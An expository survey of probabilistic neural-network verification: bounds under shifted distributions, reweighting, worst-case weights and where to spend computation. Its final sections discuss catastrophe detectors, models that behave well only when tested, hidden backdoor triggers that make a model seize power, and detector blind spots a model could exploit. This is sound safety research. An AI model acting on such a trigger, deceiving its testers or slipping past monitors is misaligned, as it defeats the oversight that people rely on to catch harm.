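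A single estimate could still be far too high. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it is at least 2^β times the true count is at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe therefore makes t estimates, divides each by 2^β and keeps the smallest result. This result exceeds the true count only if all t results do, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt). With β = 1 and ten estimates, the chance of error is at most 1 in 1,024.

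This gives a lower limit on the violation rate with 99.9% confidence. The confidence refers to the algorithm's random choices, so each new run has its own chance of giving a false limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error may be negligible for one network, but someone who computes 1,000 such limits should allow for one of them being false, without knowing which. PV's bounds have no such error rate, so Boetius and colleagues recommend them for high-risk uses.

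### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, far too many to split one by one. The best ordinary verifiers often split on neurons instead. In one case the value entering a ReLU is negative and in the other it isn't, so the ReLU is linear in each case.

In the two-neuron network above, only the second neuron needs splitting, because x + y is never negative. Where 2x − y is negative, the output is x + y, which is always safe. Everywhere else, the output is 2y − x. This single split gives the exact failure probability, 25%, whereas 273 interval calculations left a gap of 7.6 percentage points.

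Splitting on neurons produces cases that are no longer boxes. In two dimensions they are polygons with areas that are easy to work out, but with thousands of inputs their probabilities are very hard to compute. Boetius and colleagues named neuron splitting as a promising direction and gave the difficulty of computing these probabilities as the main obstacle.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating these probabilities through random sampling. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks if the probabilities are exact. Sampling helps it scale but makes its answers less certain, though nearly all of them have a confidence above 99.99%.

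They asked whether a network keeps giving the right answer with a probability of at least 95% when someone adds a little random noise to one input. Among their test networks were several sets from the 2025 edition of the verifier competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table gives the share of questions that each method answered within two minutes, using the better of BaB-prob's two versions:

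| Networks | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | 2 to 5 | 92% | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Small image classifiers | 784 to 3,072 | 17% | 59% |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV remains competitive with up to five inputs, and BaB-prob is well ahead with 30 or more. The networks in the last row have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but splitting is only a small part of why the method can handle networks this large. PROVEN, an older method that computes linear bounds once and never splits, resolved 49% of the same questions in a fraction of a second each. All these results are for noise around a single input, not the whole input distribution.

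*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to choose better boxes. It samples inputs inside an undecided box and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a simple model that cuts the box into pieces along individual inputs, and uses the pieces as new boxes. The samples are used only to choose where to cut, so CROWN still has to prove that each piece is safe or unsafe.

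On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, this left gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after one to six minutes. The gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points for a rocket-landing controller, which has only 100 hidden neurons but nine inputs. Li and colleagues stopped splitting much earlier for the rocket, so the two sets of gaps aren't directly comparable, but they acknowledge that handling many inputs is still a weakness of the method. They showed that the method improves greatly on branch and bound that always cuts the longest side, but they didn't test it against PV's better heuristic.

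*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead carries probabilities through the network along with the ranges. This gives guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output is safe. The method is theoretical and has not yet been implemented.

### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

Probabilistic methods bound outputs with the same techniques as ordinary yes-or-no verifiers, so progress in those techniques matters for both. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 3,618 questions about 553 networks, which range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and the questions about it are local, which means they concern whether small changes to a given image can alter the answer. Some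 allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values.

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The report also describes six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, tried to settle 10,000 questions about each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% for the hardest network.

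Transformers are even harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues include two image-classifying transformers, each with about 70,000 parameters and only two or three layers. To make verification feasible, their designers reduced the number of attention heads and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind whose scaling is fixed once training ends.

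## Moving a proof to a different input distribution

Most of the computation in a proof by cases goes into bounding the network's behavior on each group of inputs, and these bounds don't depend on how often the inputs occur. When the distribution changes, the bounds stay valid, and only the weights and the final sum need recalculating. Gross and colleagues make this point about their own proofs, which all use the uniform distribution. They warn that the final bound may be poor for a very different distribution, because too little computation may have gone into the inputs that are now common.

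### What carries over

For the cubic proof about lists of four numbers, the algorithm makes 178,816 checks. Each check passes or fails, so the results fit in a file of about 22 kilobytes. Anyone who has this file can work out a bound for a new distribution without running the network again.

The same goes for continuous inputs. A box that PV proves safe is safe under every distribution. BaB-prob defines its cases by whether the values entering certain neurons are negative. These cases are also reusable, but their weights are harder to recalculate. Wang and Tsiotras reduce each weight to the probability that the input satisfies a set of linear inequalities. This is easy to compute if the inputs are normally distributed, and otherwise takes numerical integration or random sampling.

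Reliability engineers already estimate how often inputs occur separately from how often a model fails on them. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, by Zhao and colleagues, divides a square into 250 × 250 cells in an example with two inputs. A follow-up, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), estimates each cell's frequency and the classifier's failure rate within it in separate steps. Moving the classifier to a new setting therefore requires new cell frequencies and a new weighted sum of failure rates. The 62,500 failure rates themselves can stay the same if the cells are small enough that the mix of inputs inside each one doesn't matter.

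Results can be reused across distributions even when the set of inputs is infinite. Gross and colleagues note that a computer can in principle calculate average performance over infinitely many inputs, provided that the probability density is computable and the set is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges). For example, suppose the toy network has loss |3x − 2| for x between 0 and 1. We can cut the interval into 1,500 equal pieces and calculate the loss at the middle of each. Within a piece, the loss never differs from its middle value by more than 0.001. If we weight each middle value by the exact probability of its piece, the sum is therefore within 0.001 of the true average under any distribution. A 0-or-1 loss is harder to handle because it jumps, and no single value is close to the loss throughout a piece that contains a jump, however small the piece is.

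The per-case bounds depend on what counts as a right answer. If new medical guidelines change the correct dose for infants, the hospital's old limit on the dosing error for infants no longer holds, even if the hospital sees the same patients. The engineers then have to prove a new limit.

### Lists of independently drawn numbers

Suppose that each number in a list is drawn independently, and that the number t has probability p(t). The cubic proof's cases fix the largest number m, the final number q, and how many of the other places, c, hold a number smaller than m. Let P be the total probability of the smaller numbers that passed the check in this case. For lists of n numbers, the certified part of the case has the weight

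p(q) × (n − 1 choose c) × p(m)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᶜ × Pᶜ.

The factors are the probability of the final number, the number of ways to choose which c places hold smaller numbers, the probability that the remaining places all hold m, and the probability that the c places all hold numbers that passed. If q is smaller than m, at least one other place must hold m, so c is at most n − 2. Adding these weights over all cases gives the proved accuracy under p.

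With the uniform distribution, every p(t) is 1/64. If s smaller numbers passed, P is s/64, and the formula becomes (n − 1 choose c) × sᶜ / 64ⁿ, which is the number of lists the original algorithm counts divided by the number of possible lists. In the earlier case, with largest number 50, final number 20 and two smaller numbers elsewhere, 48 candidates passed. The formula gives 3 × 48² / 64⁴, or 6,912 lists out of 16,777,216, as before.

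A different p can considerably change how much of this case the proof certifies. The proof covers an input in this case only if both smaller numbers avoid 48 and 49, the numbers that failed. Under the uniform distribution, 48 and 49 make up 4% of the probability below 50, so the proof certifies 92% of the case. If they made up half of that probability, it would certify only 25%.

The cubic proof's bound can become much weaker when the numbers in a list tend to be close together. As a rough approximation, suppose the proof certifies every list with no number exactly one below the largest. Under the uniform distribution, this covers 93.9% of lists, close to the actual average bound of 95.3%. If a user sends only numbers from 40 to 49, all equally likely, it covers 65.6%. The network might be just as accurate on these lists, but a proof that mainly covers larger gaps can't show it. There are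 only 10,000 such lists, so running the network on all of them would give the exact accuracy with about 1,700 times less computation than the full brute-force proof.

The formula needs only a small change if the numbers are independent but each place has its own distribution. The proof already allows for the worst order, so the set of numbers that passed is the same for every place. For each choice of which places hold smaller numbers, we multiply the places' probabilities, then add the products. In the case above there are three choices, one for each place where the 50 could be.

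### When the numbers are correlated

The numbers in a real input are rarely independent. For example, in a list of consecutive temperature readings, a 50 is much more likely to follow a 49 than a 12. The case weights are still well defined, but they are no longer products of simple factors. In general, calculating them requires the probability of every individual list, so it may involve going through all the lists, which the proof itself avoids. There are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers.

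We can still compute the weights for some kinds of correlation. If each number depends only on the one before it, we can go through the list one place at a time, keeping track of the latest number and how many smaller numbers have appeared so far. Doing this separately for each of the 6,301 cases takes tens of millions of operations for lists of four, about as many as the cubic proof. But the computation grows with the fourth power of the vocabulary size, so for large vocabularies the weights would take far more computation than the proof.

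If nobody has a formula for the distribution, one can estimate the weights from a sample. Suppose that 93% of 10,000 lists from a user's records fall in certified cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the true share is at least 91.8% with 95% confidence. But anyone who has the lists can usually also run the network on them and measure its accuracy, which estimates the accuracy itself rather than just a lower limit on it. Estimating the weights is more useful when the right answers are expensive to obtain, as they might be for drug doses.

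*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* gives bounds that hold for every input distribution consistent with the available information. It describes each input by a list of intervals, each with a range for its probability. It also allows a range for the copula, the function that describes how the inputs depend on one another.

Dependence between inputs can greatly change how often a proof's conditions hold. Suppose a network is safe whenever ten sensor readings are all within their normal ranges, and each reading is normal 95% of the time. If the readings are independent, they are all normal 59.9% of the time. If their dependence is unknown, the figure could be anywhere from 50%, when no two readings are ever abnormal together, to 95%, when they are always abnormal together. The proof then guarantees safety only 50% of the time. Assuming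 independence would raise this to 59.9%, which might be false.

### Is there a useful bound for every distribution?

Gross and colleagues also write that their proofs can bound a network's performance on any distribution over valid lists, because the proofs bound each group of lists separately. The proved accuracy under a distribution is the probability that a list drawn from it is certified. This bound holds for any distribution, but it is 0% if the distribution gives all its probability to uncertified lists, however well the network does on them.

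Lists of very small numbers are a realistic example, because the copying table fails for the numbers from 0 to 5 in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. The cubic proof probably certifies very few of the 1,296 lists that contain only these numbers.

These lists have a weight of only 0.008% under the uniform distribution, so they hardly affect the bound. We also can't infer much about the network's accuracy on them from its true average accuracy. An average network gets about 13,400 lists wrong, ten times the size of this group, so it could be right or wrong on every list in the group.

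How much this matters under another distribution depends on the length of the list. If each number independently has a 90% chance of being 5 or less, then every number is 5 or less in 66% of lists of four, but in only 12% of lists of 20. If the chance is 50%, the figures are 6% and about one in a million.

The group is small enough for brute force. Running the network on all 1,296 of its lists takes about 2³³ FLOPs, using Gross and colleagues' way of counting. That is over 300 times as many as the cubic proof takes, but about 1/13,000 as many as brute force over every list. The exact results could replace the cubic proof's results for this group and would remain valid for any distribution.

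When the future distribution is unknown, Gross and colleagues suggest defining a very broad distribution that covers the possibilities. The uniform distribution over all lists is broad in this sense, but a good average under it doesn't guarantee a good average under every distribution it covers. If no list becomes more than k times as likely as it was under the uniform distribution, the average loss can grow by at most a factor of k. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of lists uncertified, so at k = 22 the bound on average loss is above 1 and vacuous. To get a useful bound for an unknown distribution, we have to restrict how far it can differ from the uniform one.

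### Bounds over a set of distributions

Suppose the hospital expects its mix of patients to change but is confident that no group will become more than ten times as common. Multiplying the old bound of 0.0054 by ten gives 0.054, which is valid but unnecessarily high, because the four weights have to add up to 1 and so can't all grow tenfold.

The highest possible bound comes from giving as much weight as allowed to the case with the highest limit, then to the next highest, until the weights add up to 1:

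| Case | Limit on the loss | Old weight | Worst allowed weight | Weight × limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature newborns | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Infants | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Children | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Adults | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |

The result is 0.045. It is the same whether the tenfold cap applies to each group or to each patient, because the limits hold for everyone in a group. The cap is an assumption about the future that the proof can't establish.

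Repeating the calculation with other caps shows how the bound moves from the hospital's own distribution to the worst case:

| Largest allowed growth | Old bound × growth | Worst allowed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| 2 | 0.0108 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 1 |

This is a small problem in distributionally robust optimisation, where the aim is to find decisions that do well under the worst distribution in a set. Here the network is fixed, so only the worst distribution has to be found. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) uses the fact that a weighted sum reaches its highest value at an extreme point of the set of allowed weights, meaning a point that doesn't lie between two others in the set. With caps on the weights, such a point has at most one weight that is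 neither zero nor at its cap. Giving the worst cases as much weight as their caps allow, starting with the very worst, finds the extreme point with the highest sum.

In finance, the 0.045 is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 90% level, which is the average loss among the worst 10% of outcomes. Here the losses are the proved limits. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) expresses CVaR at level α as the highest average loss when each probability can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α), which is 10 for α = 0.9. In the hospital, premature newborns, infants and children together make up exactly the worst 10%.

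An equivalent formula for CVaR, with Z for the loss, is

the minimum over t of: t + (average of max(Z − t, 0)) / (1 − α).

Any value of t gives a valid upper bound, so a proof can use one value without showing that it gives the smallest bound. With t = 0, the formula gives the crude bound of 0.054. With t = 0.02, it gives 0.02 + 10 × (0.019 × 0.08 + 0.001 × 0.98) = 0.045.

If the hospital is sure that most of its patients will still come from the old distribution, it can get a smaller upper bound on the average. Suppose four in five do, and the rest come from a distribution that satisfies the tenfold cap. The worst average is then 0.8 × 0.0054 + 0.2 × 0.045, or about 0.013. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* also includes this kind of mixture.

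For accuracy, the two calculations give the same answer until the bound becomes vacuous. Certified lists have a limit of 0, so the worst distribution makes every uncertified list as probable as the cap allows. With a tenfold cap, the total probability of uncertified lists under the cubic proof rises from 4.7% to 47%, and the proved accuracy falls from 95.3% to about 53%. The true accuracy of an average network could fall only from 99.92% to 99.2%, because its actual errors are much rarer than its uncertified lists. The gap between proved and true accuracy grows tenfold, so a proof that is good enough for one distribution may be much too loose for a set of them.

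### Small shifts in continuous inputs

Caps on probabilities don't suit every kind of change. A sensor that starts to read slightly too high, for example, may produce values that never occurred before, and no finite cap allows for those. A common alternative is to limit the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, which is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one into the other.

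*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) turns such a limit into a guarantee for a trained model. It assumes covariate shift, meaning the input distribution changes but the relationship between inputs and right answers doesn't. A verifier proves a limit K on how fast the loss can change as the input moves. If the Wasserstein distance is at most r, the average loss can rise by at most K × r.

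The toy network with loss |3x − 2| has K = 3 and an average loss of 5/6 under the uniform distribution. If inputs move by 0.1 on average, the new average loss is at most 5/6 + 0.3, or about 1.13. If the average movement can be more than about 0.39, this bound exceeds the worst-case bound of 2 and is no longer useful. A 0-or-1 loss on continuous inputs has no finite K, because a tiny movement across the boundary changes the loss from 0 to 1. The bound therefore requires a loss that changes gradually, such as one based on the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

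Averages over rare, bad outcomes are more sensitive to such shifts. For a loss that is linear in the input, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that a shift can raise the average loss over the worst tenth of inputs ten times as much as it can raise the overall average. In the worst case, 90% of the inputs stay where they are and the whole permitted shift is applied to the other 10%.

### What happens when the weights come from data

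Some statistical methods already adjust guarantees for a new distribution. Their guarantees are weaker than proofs because they rely on samples, but the results show what reweighting can and can't repair. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough to meet a target for precision, the share of their answers that are right. One of its tests uses CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set.

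When the paper raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, a system with its old settings had a precision of only 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new shares restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered more requests but with lower precision.

Reweighting did not help when the right outcomes changed but the requests stayed the same, because the weights correct only for changes in the requests. When 5% of outcomes changed, new labelled examples restored precision to 0.913, but the system answered only about half as many requests as before. When 10% changed, it stopped answering. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a change in 2.5% of outcomes within 2,000 test requests only 11.3% of the time.

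*Certify or Refuse* (2026) examines how much data this kind of certificate needs when the inputs shift. The practical version has to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and it needs far more samples than a version given the true weights. In the paper's one test on a real workload, the method never issued a certificate. A proof with fixed per-case bounds avoids part of this problem because it needs data only for the weights, not for the network's behaviour, but the weights still have to be right.

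### Where to spend more computation

If a reweighted bound turns out too loose, someone has to decide which cases to work on. The total bound is Σ wᵢBᵢ, so lowering Bᵢ by some amount lowers the total by wᵢ times that amount. The best next step is therefore the one with the highest value of

weight × expected drop in the per-case bound / computation required.

Moving an hour of computation from a case with a lower value to one with a higher value lowers the total. Following this rule gives the best overall division when computation comes in small amounts and each case yields less as work on it continues. With a few large, all-or-nothing jobs it is only a rule of thumb, because the best job may not fit in the remaining time.

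Suppose the hospital's engineers think they can halve the limits for adults, children and infants, and reduce the limit for premature newborns from 1 to 0.05. The last three columns give the expected reduction in the total bound per hour of computation.

| Case | Expected drop | Hours | Hospital's own patients | With a neonatal unit | Four equally common cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.00013 |
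| Children | 0.01 | 1 | **0.00080** | 0.00080 | 0.0025 |
| Infants | 0.05 | 2 | 0.00048 | 0.00025 | 0.0063 |
| Premature newborns | 0.95 | 10 | 0.00010 | **0.00095** | **0.024** |

For the hospital's own patients, children should come first, although they have neither the largest weight nor the highest limit. After the neonatal unit opens and premature newborns make up 1% of patients, the newborns narrowly become the best choice. If the four cases are equally common, premature newborns are the best choice by far.

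For a set of distributions, the engineers can use the worst allowed weights in the same formula. With the tenfold cap, children again come first, at 0.008 per hour. The worst weights depend on which cases have the highest limits, so they may change and the engineers need to recalculate them after each improvement.

If doubling the computation on a case halves its limit, the best division gives each case computation in proportion to the square root of its weight, rather than the weight itself, other things being equal. A case that becomes 100 times more common should then get about ten times as much computation relative to the others.

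The same rule shows when a finer check is worthwhile in the transformer proofs. In the case with largest number 50 and final number 20, the original 50 checks certified 6,912 lists, or about 138 per check. Checking pairs of smaller numbers would take 1,225 more checks and certify 288 more lists, or about one for every four checks. Under the uniform distribution, that computation would probably be more useful elsewhere. But all 288 lists contain exactly one 48, so if 48 were 100 times as common relative to the numbers below it, the gain from the extra checks would be about 100 times as large relative to the gain from the original ones.

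Automated verifiers use simpler versions of the rule. PV works on the most probable undecided boxes first, and Li and colleagues also use probability to decide what to refine next. BaB-prob picks the case with the largest gap between its upper and lower probability bounds. This gap can be much smaller than the case's probability, because the linear bounds may already have settled part of the case. None of these methods accounts for how much computation a case will need.

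## Aiming a guarantee at rare catastrophic failures

The hospital's first bound limits the average dosing error to 0.0054, although the engineers have proved nothing about premature newborns, who make up one patient in 1,000. The bound would still hold if all of these newborns got a dose with the largest possible error.

The same can happen with any dangerous region, meaning a group of inputs on which failures would do exceptional harm. A bound on the average loss limits the loss on a single input to the bound divided by that input's probability. The same holds for a whole region. If e is the bound on the average loss and p is the region's probability, then

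average loss inside the region ≤ e / p.

For premature newborns, the limit is 0.0054 / 0.001 = 5.4, which is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 1. To guarantee an average error of 0.05 for newborns from the overall average alone, the engineers would need e = 0.00005. The adults' part of the bound is already 18 times that, so the engineers would have to put much of their work into patients whose doses are accurate enough.

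### Small failure rates and many uses

Rare failures add up when people use a system often. If each use fails with probability at most q, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is at most N × q, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose an AI assistant answers 10 million requests a day, or 3.65 billion a year. A failure rate of one in 365 billion keeps the chance of at least one failure in a year to at most 1%. If the rate is one in a billion and failures are independent, the chance is 97%.

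The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world (*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*). By this definition, destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is not, although it is clearly undesirable.

ARC also points out that an AI system is typically used for longer than it is trained, so a constant failure rate can be low enough to escape notice in training and still lead to a catastrophe later. For example, a model that fails on one in a million requests has about a 90% chance of passing all of 100,000 tests. At 10 million requests a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

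### Changing the weights, the loss or the claim

The engineers can direct the proof at premature newborns by raising their weight, multiplying their loss, or stating a separate limit for them. The table compares these options before and after the engineers lower the newborns' limit from 1 to 0.05.

| What the bound limits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss for the hospital's own patients | 0.0054 | 0.00445 |
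| Average loss if newborns were 1,000 times as common relative to other patients | 0.502 | 0.0272 |
| Average loss if newborns' losses counted 1,000 times as much | 1.0044 | 0.0544 |
| Loss of each premature newborn | 1 | 0.05 |

Raising the weight and multiplying the loss give the same sum, apart from a constant factor. Multiplying either a region's loss or its weight by h changes its term from p × B to h × p × B. But weights have to add up to 1, so in the reweighted version we also divide every term by 1 − p + hp. Here that is 1.999, so the bounds in the second row are about half of those in the third. The engineers would therefore have the same priorities among the cases with either option.

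The equivalence no longer holds if the harm depends on the output as well as the input. The same patient might get a dose that is slightly too low or one that is ten times too high. Increasing the weight on that patient's input makes both errors count more, while a loss function can give the overdose a much larger penalty. Gross and colleagues state their general theorem for any score with a formal specification, so it allows either option, although their own proofs cover only accuracy.

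When harm depends on the output, it helps to try to prove that the network is always right on each case and, separately, that it at least avoids catastrophic errors there. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a catastrophic one has a loss of 1,000. Let u be the share of inputs that the proof hasn't certified as right, and v the share for which it hasn't ruled out a catastrophic error. The average loss is then at most u + 999v. With u = 4.7% and v = 0.001%, the bound is 0.057. If the proof doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, every uncertified input counts as a possible catastrophe and the bound is 47.

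Ruling out catastrophes can be much easier than proving that a network's answers are right. For instance, if a simple program caps every dose at a safe maximum, no patient can get an overdose, whatever the network calculates.

A reader needs the new weights to interpret the reweighted bound. Dividing the table's 0.0272 by the newborns' new weight of about 0.5 gives an upper limit of 0.054 on their average loss. The same division for the hospital's own patients gives a limit of 4.45. The 0.0272 itself isn't a forecast for any real hospital.

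A reader needs to know the loss scale to interpret a harm-weighted bound. If a minor error, such as a clumsy sentence, has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000, then a bound of 1 on the average loss allows one catastrophe in 1,000 uses, or a minor error in every use. Guaranteeing a catastrophe rate of at most one in 365 billion with the same bound would require giving a catastrophe a loss of 365 billion. Somebody has to choose these losses and defend them, because how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one death can't be worked out mathematically.

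A separate limit for the dangerous region avoids both problems. It holds however common the region is, and a reader only needs to know how the engineers defined it. But the engineers can define the region only if they know where the danger is.

### Searching for the most dangerous distribution

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a training scheme that includes a search for the danger:

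1. Build a catastrophe detector C, which examines an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a group of language models that investigate each output carefully.
2. Adjust a distribution D over inputs so that the average of C(M(x)), the probability of a detected catastrophe, is as high as possible.
3. At the same time, train the model M to make this probability as low as possible.

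A small example shows how the steps interact. Suppose an assistant gets three kinds of requests:

| Requests | Share in normal use | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 1 in a billion |
| Technical | 9.99% | 1 in 10 million |
| Unusual | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

In normal use, the overall chance of failure is about one in 48 million per request. A search that can change only the share of each type of request would make every request unusual, which raises the chance to one in 10,000. Training then reduces failures on unusual requests. Once their failure rate falls below one in 10 million, the search switches to technical requests, and so on.

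Developers already use adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that make a model fail and the developers train the model on them. They can't do this if the red team finds no such inputs. ARC proposes treating the team's procedure for producing inputs as a distribution over inputs. The procedure may have a tiny chance of producing a catastrophic input even if it never has. A good estimate of that chance would show developers which changes to the model reduce it, even without an example of failure.

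This scheme is closely related to a worst-case guarantee. The highest average over all distributions equals the highest value on any single input, so a perfect search that returned 0 would show that the model never triggers the detector. Real searches try only some distributions, so a low result might mean that the search missed the dangerous ones. A guarantee would require a proof that covers a whole set of distributions, as with the tenfold cap on the hospital's patients.

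Checking every output with the detector during deployment could make the training unnecessary, but ARC expects the detector to be too slow for that, and blocking an output in an emergency might itself be catastrophic. Sampling is also too slow to measure the probability in step 2 when catastrophes are rare, so ARC wants to estimate that probability from the structure of the model.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher doubts that the search is feasible. It is hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is a realistic input, and it seems harder still to predict that a model will misbehave somewhere in it without being able to name an example. The researcher also worries that training against an imperfect estimate would teach the model to lower the estimate without reducing the danger. Even so, they consider the idea promising and think experiments with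 much simpler tools could be fairly useful.

ARC has not yet built the whole scheme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of its researchers, reports that ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, whose distribution nobody can write down exactly. ARC has also done little recent work on defining mathematically which behaviour to reward.

### Turning catastrophe into something a program can check

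A proof about catastrophes needs a precise test for them, and the guarantee covers only what the test detects. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a language model continued stories, and the researchers trained a classifier to detect continuations in which someone gets injured. This narrow test made failures easy to count, but it defined a failure as whatever the classifier flagged.

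When a model is more capable than its overseers, ARC suggests using a weaker AI system that people trust. The weaker system would get more time to think, and it could question the stronger model about each part of a plan, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

Such a detector can be useful even if it misses most catastrophes. Suppose it catches each catastrophe with probability at least d, and a proof limits the rate of alarms to b. The true rate of catastrophes is then at most b / d. With b at one in a trillion and d at 1%, the limit is one in 10 billion. But if the detector has no chance of catching some kind of catastrophe, d is 0 and the proof doesn't limit the rate of catastrophes. A model that could identify such blind spots might do harm without raising an alarm.

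False alarms can also make a dangerous model hard to distinguish from a harmless one. Suppose a dangerous model causes a catastrophe once in a million uses and the detector catches 1% of these catastrophes. If the detector also raises one false alarm in a billion uses, the dangerous model sets it off 11 times as often as a harmless one. If it raises one false alarm in a million uses, the difference shrinks to 1%, which is too small for a moderately accurate estimate to detect.

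ARC hopes to catch deliberate deception by looking at why an output appears harmless. An output may appear harmless because it is, or because the model chose it to look that way. ARC would add an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 when an output avoids triggering the catastrophe detector for an unusual reason, and would train the model to avoid triggering either detector. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside for now.

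### When nobody knows the trigger

The dangerous region may also be impossible to find in advance. In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, perhaps one test input in a million would suggest that date, but in 2032 nearly all real inputs would. A bound on the average loss under today's distribution could be excellent but would no longer be relevant in 2032.

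Testers could at least try inputs that mention 2032. A harder example, from ARC's founder Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model behaves well until an input contains the number's prime factors, then tries to seize power. A tester who can't factor the number can't produce the trigger, and a random prime of the right size has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being one of the factors. *Low Probability Estimation* argues that such a small probability would disappear in the noise during training, so the model would keep the trigger.

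ARC responds by allowing distributions that people can describe but can't sample from. For example, "the prime factors of RSA-2048" identifies one exact input, even for someone who can't calculate it. A method that worked from the description might discover how the model would respond to that input, and ARC wants to be able to use such a method to remove the behaviour. Someone would still have to think of the description, though. ARC acknowledges that testers may be unable to tell whether the model is dangerous if they don't know about an input or can't produce it. It hopes testers can eventually understand future inputs as well as the model does. The former ARC researcher spent a year there without working out what that would mean in practice.

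Some hidden dangers may be easier to detect. A deceptive model that tries to behave well only during tests will probably mistake a test for real use occasionally. ARC argues that this gives it a much higher rate of catastrophes than a harmless model, since complex catastrophic plans don't arise by accident. Even a rough estimate of that rate could then distinguish the two. This argument fails for the RSA-2048 trigger, because a model can recognise it with no risk of mistaking a test for real use.

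A worst-case proof doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. If an input containing the factors makes the model dangerous, no sound proof can establish that every input is safe, and the case containing that input would stay uncertified. But loose proofs also leave many harmless cases uncertified, so the engineers wouldn't know whether an uncertified case contained a trigger or their method was just too weak to certify it. A weighted bound wouldn't rule out the trigger either, because the probability of failure can be below one in a trillion even if the model fails on an input with a probability of one in 10³⁰⁰.

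### One harmful input in a large case

Suppose a case contains half of all inputs and the network handles all of them safely except one, which has a probability of one in a trillion. The per-case bound has to hold for that input too, so with a 0-or-1 loss the case adds 0.5 to the total instead of 0.000000000001. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000, the case adds 500. The larger the loss for catastrophes, the more an uncertified case adds to the total, even if the case is harmless.

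Splitting the case can remove most of this error. If each split halves the probability, and the proof certifies the half without the harmful input, then after 30 splits the uncertified part has a probability of less than one in 2 billion. This works well for one harmful input or a small cluster. If harmful inputs are scattered through the case, the proof has to isolate each one, so the number of splits grows with the number of harmful inputs.

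### Guaranteed safe AI

Another way to deal with unknown triggers is to check what an AI system tries to do, whatever input prompted it. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Nora Ammann, a co-author, summarises them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI system doesn't act on the world directly. Its outputs first pass through a framework with three parts:

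- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that a proposed action meets the specification if the world model is right.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, doesn't expect direct proofs about the parameters of large transformers to be practical. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he instead describes a gatekeeper, a program that stands between the AI system and the world. The AI system has to supply a solution and a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is simple and takes little computation, even if finding one is very hard. If a hidden trigger changed what the AI system proposed, the gatekeeper would still block any solution without a valid proof.

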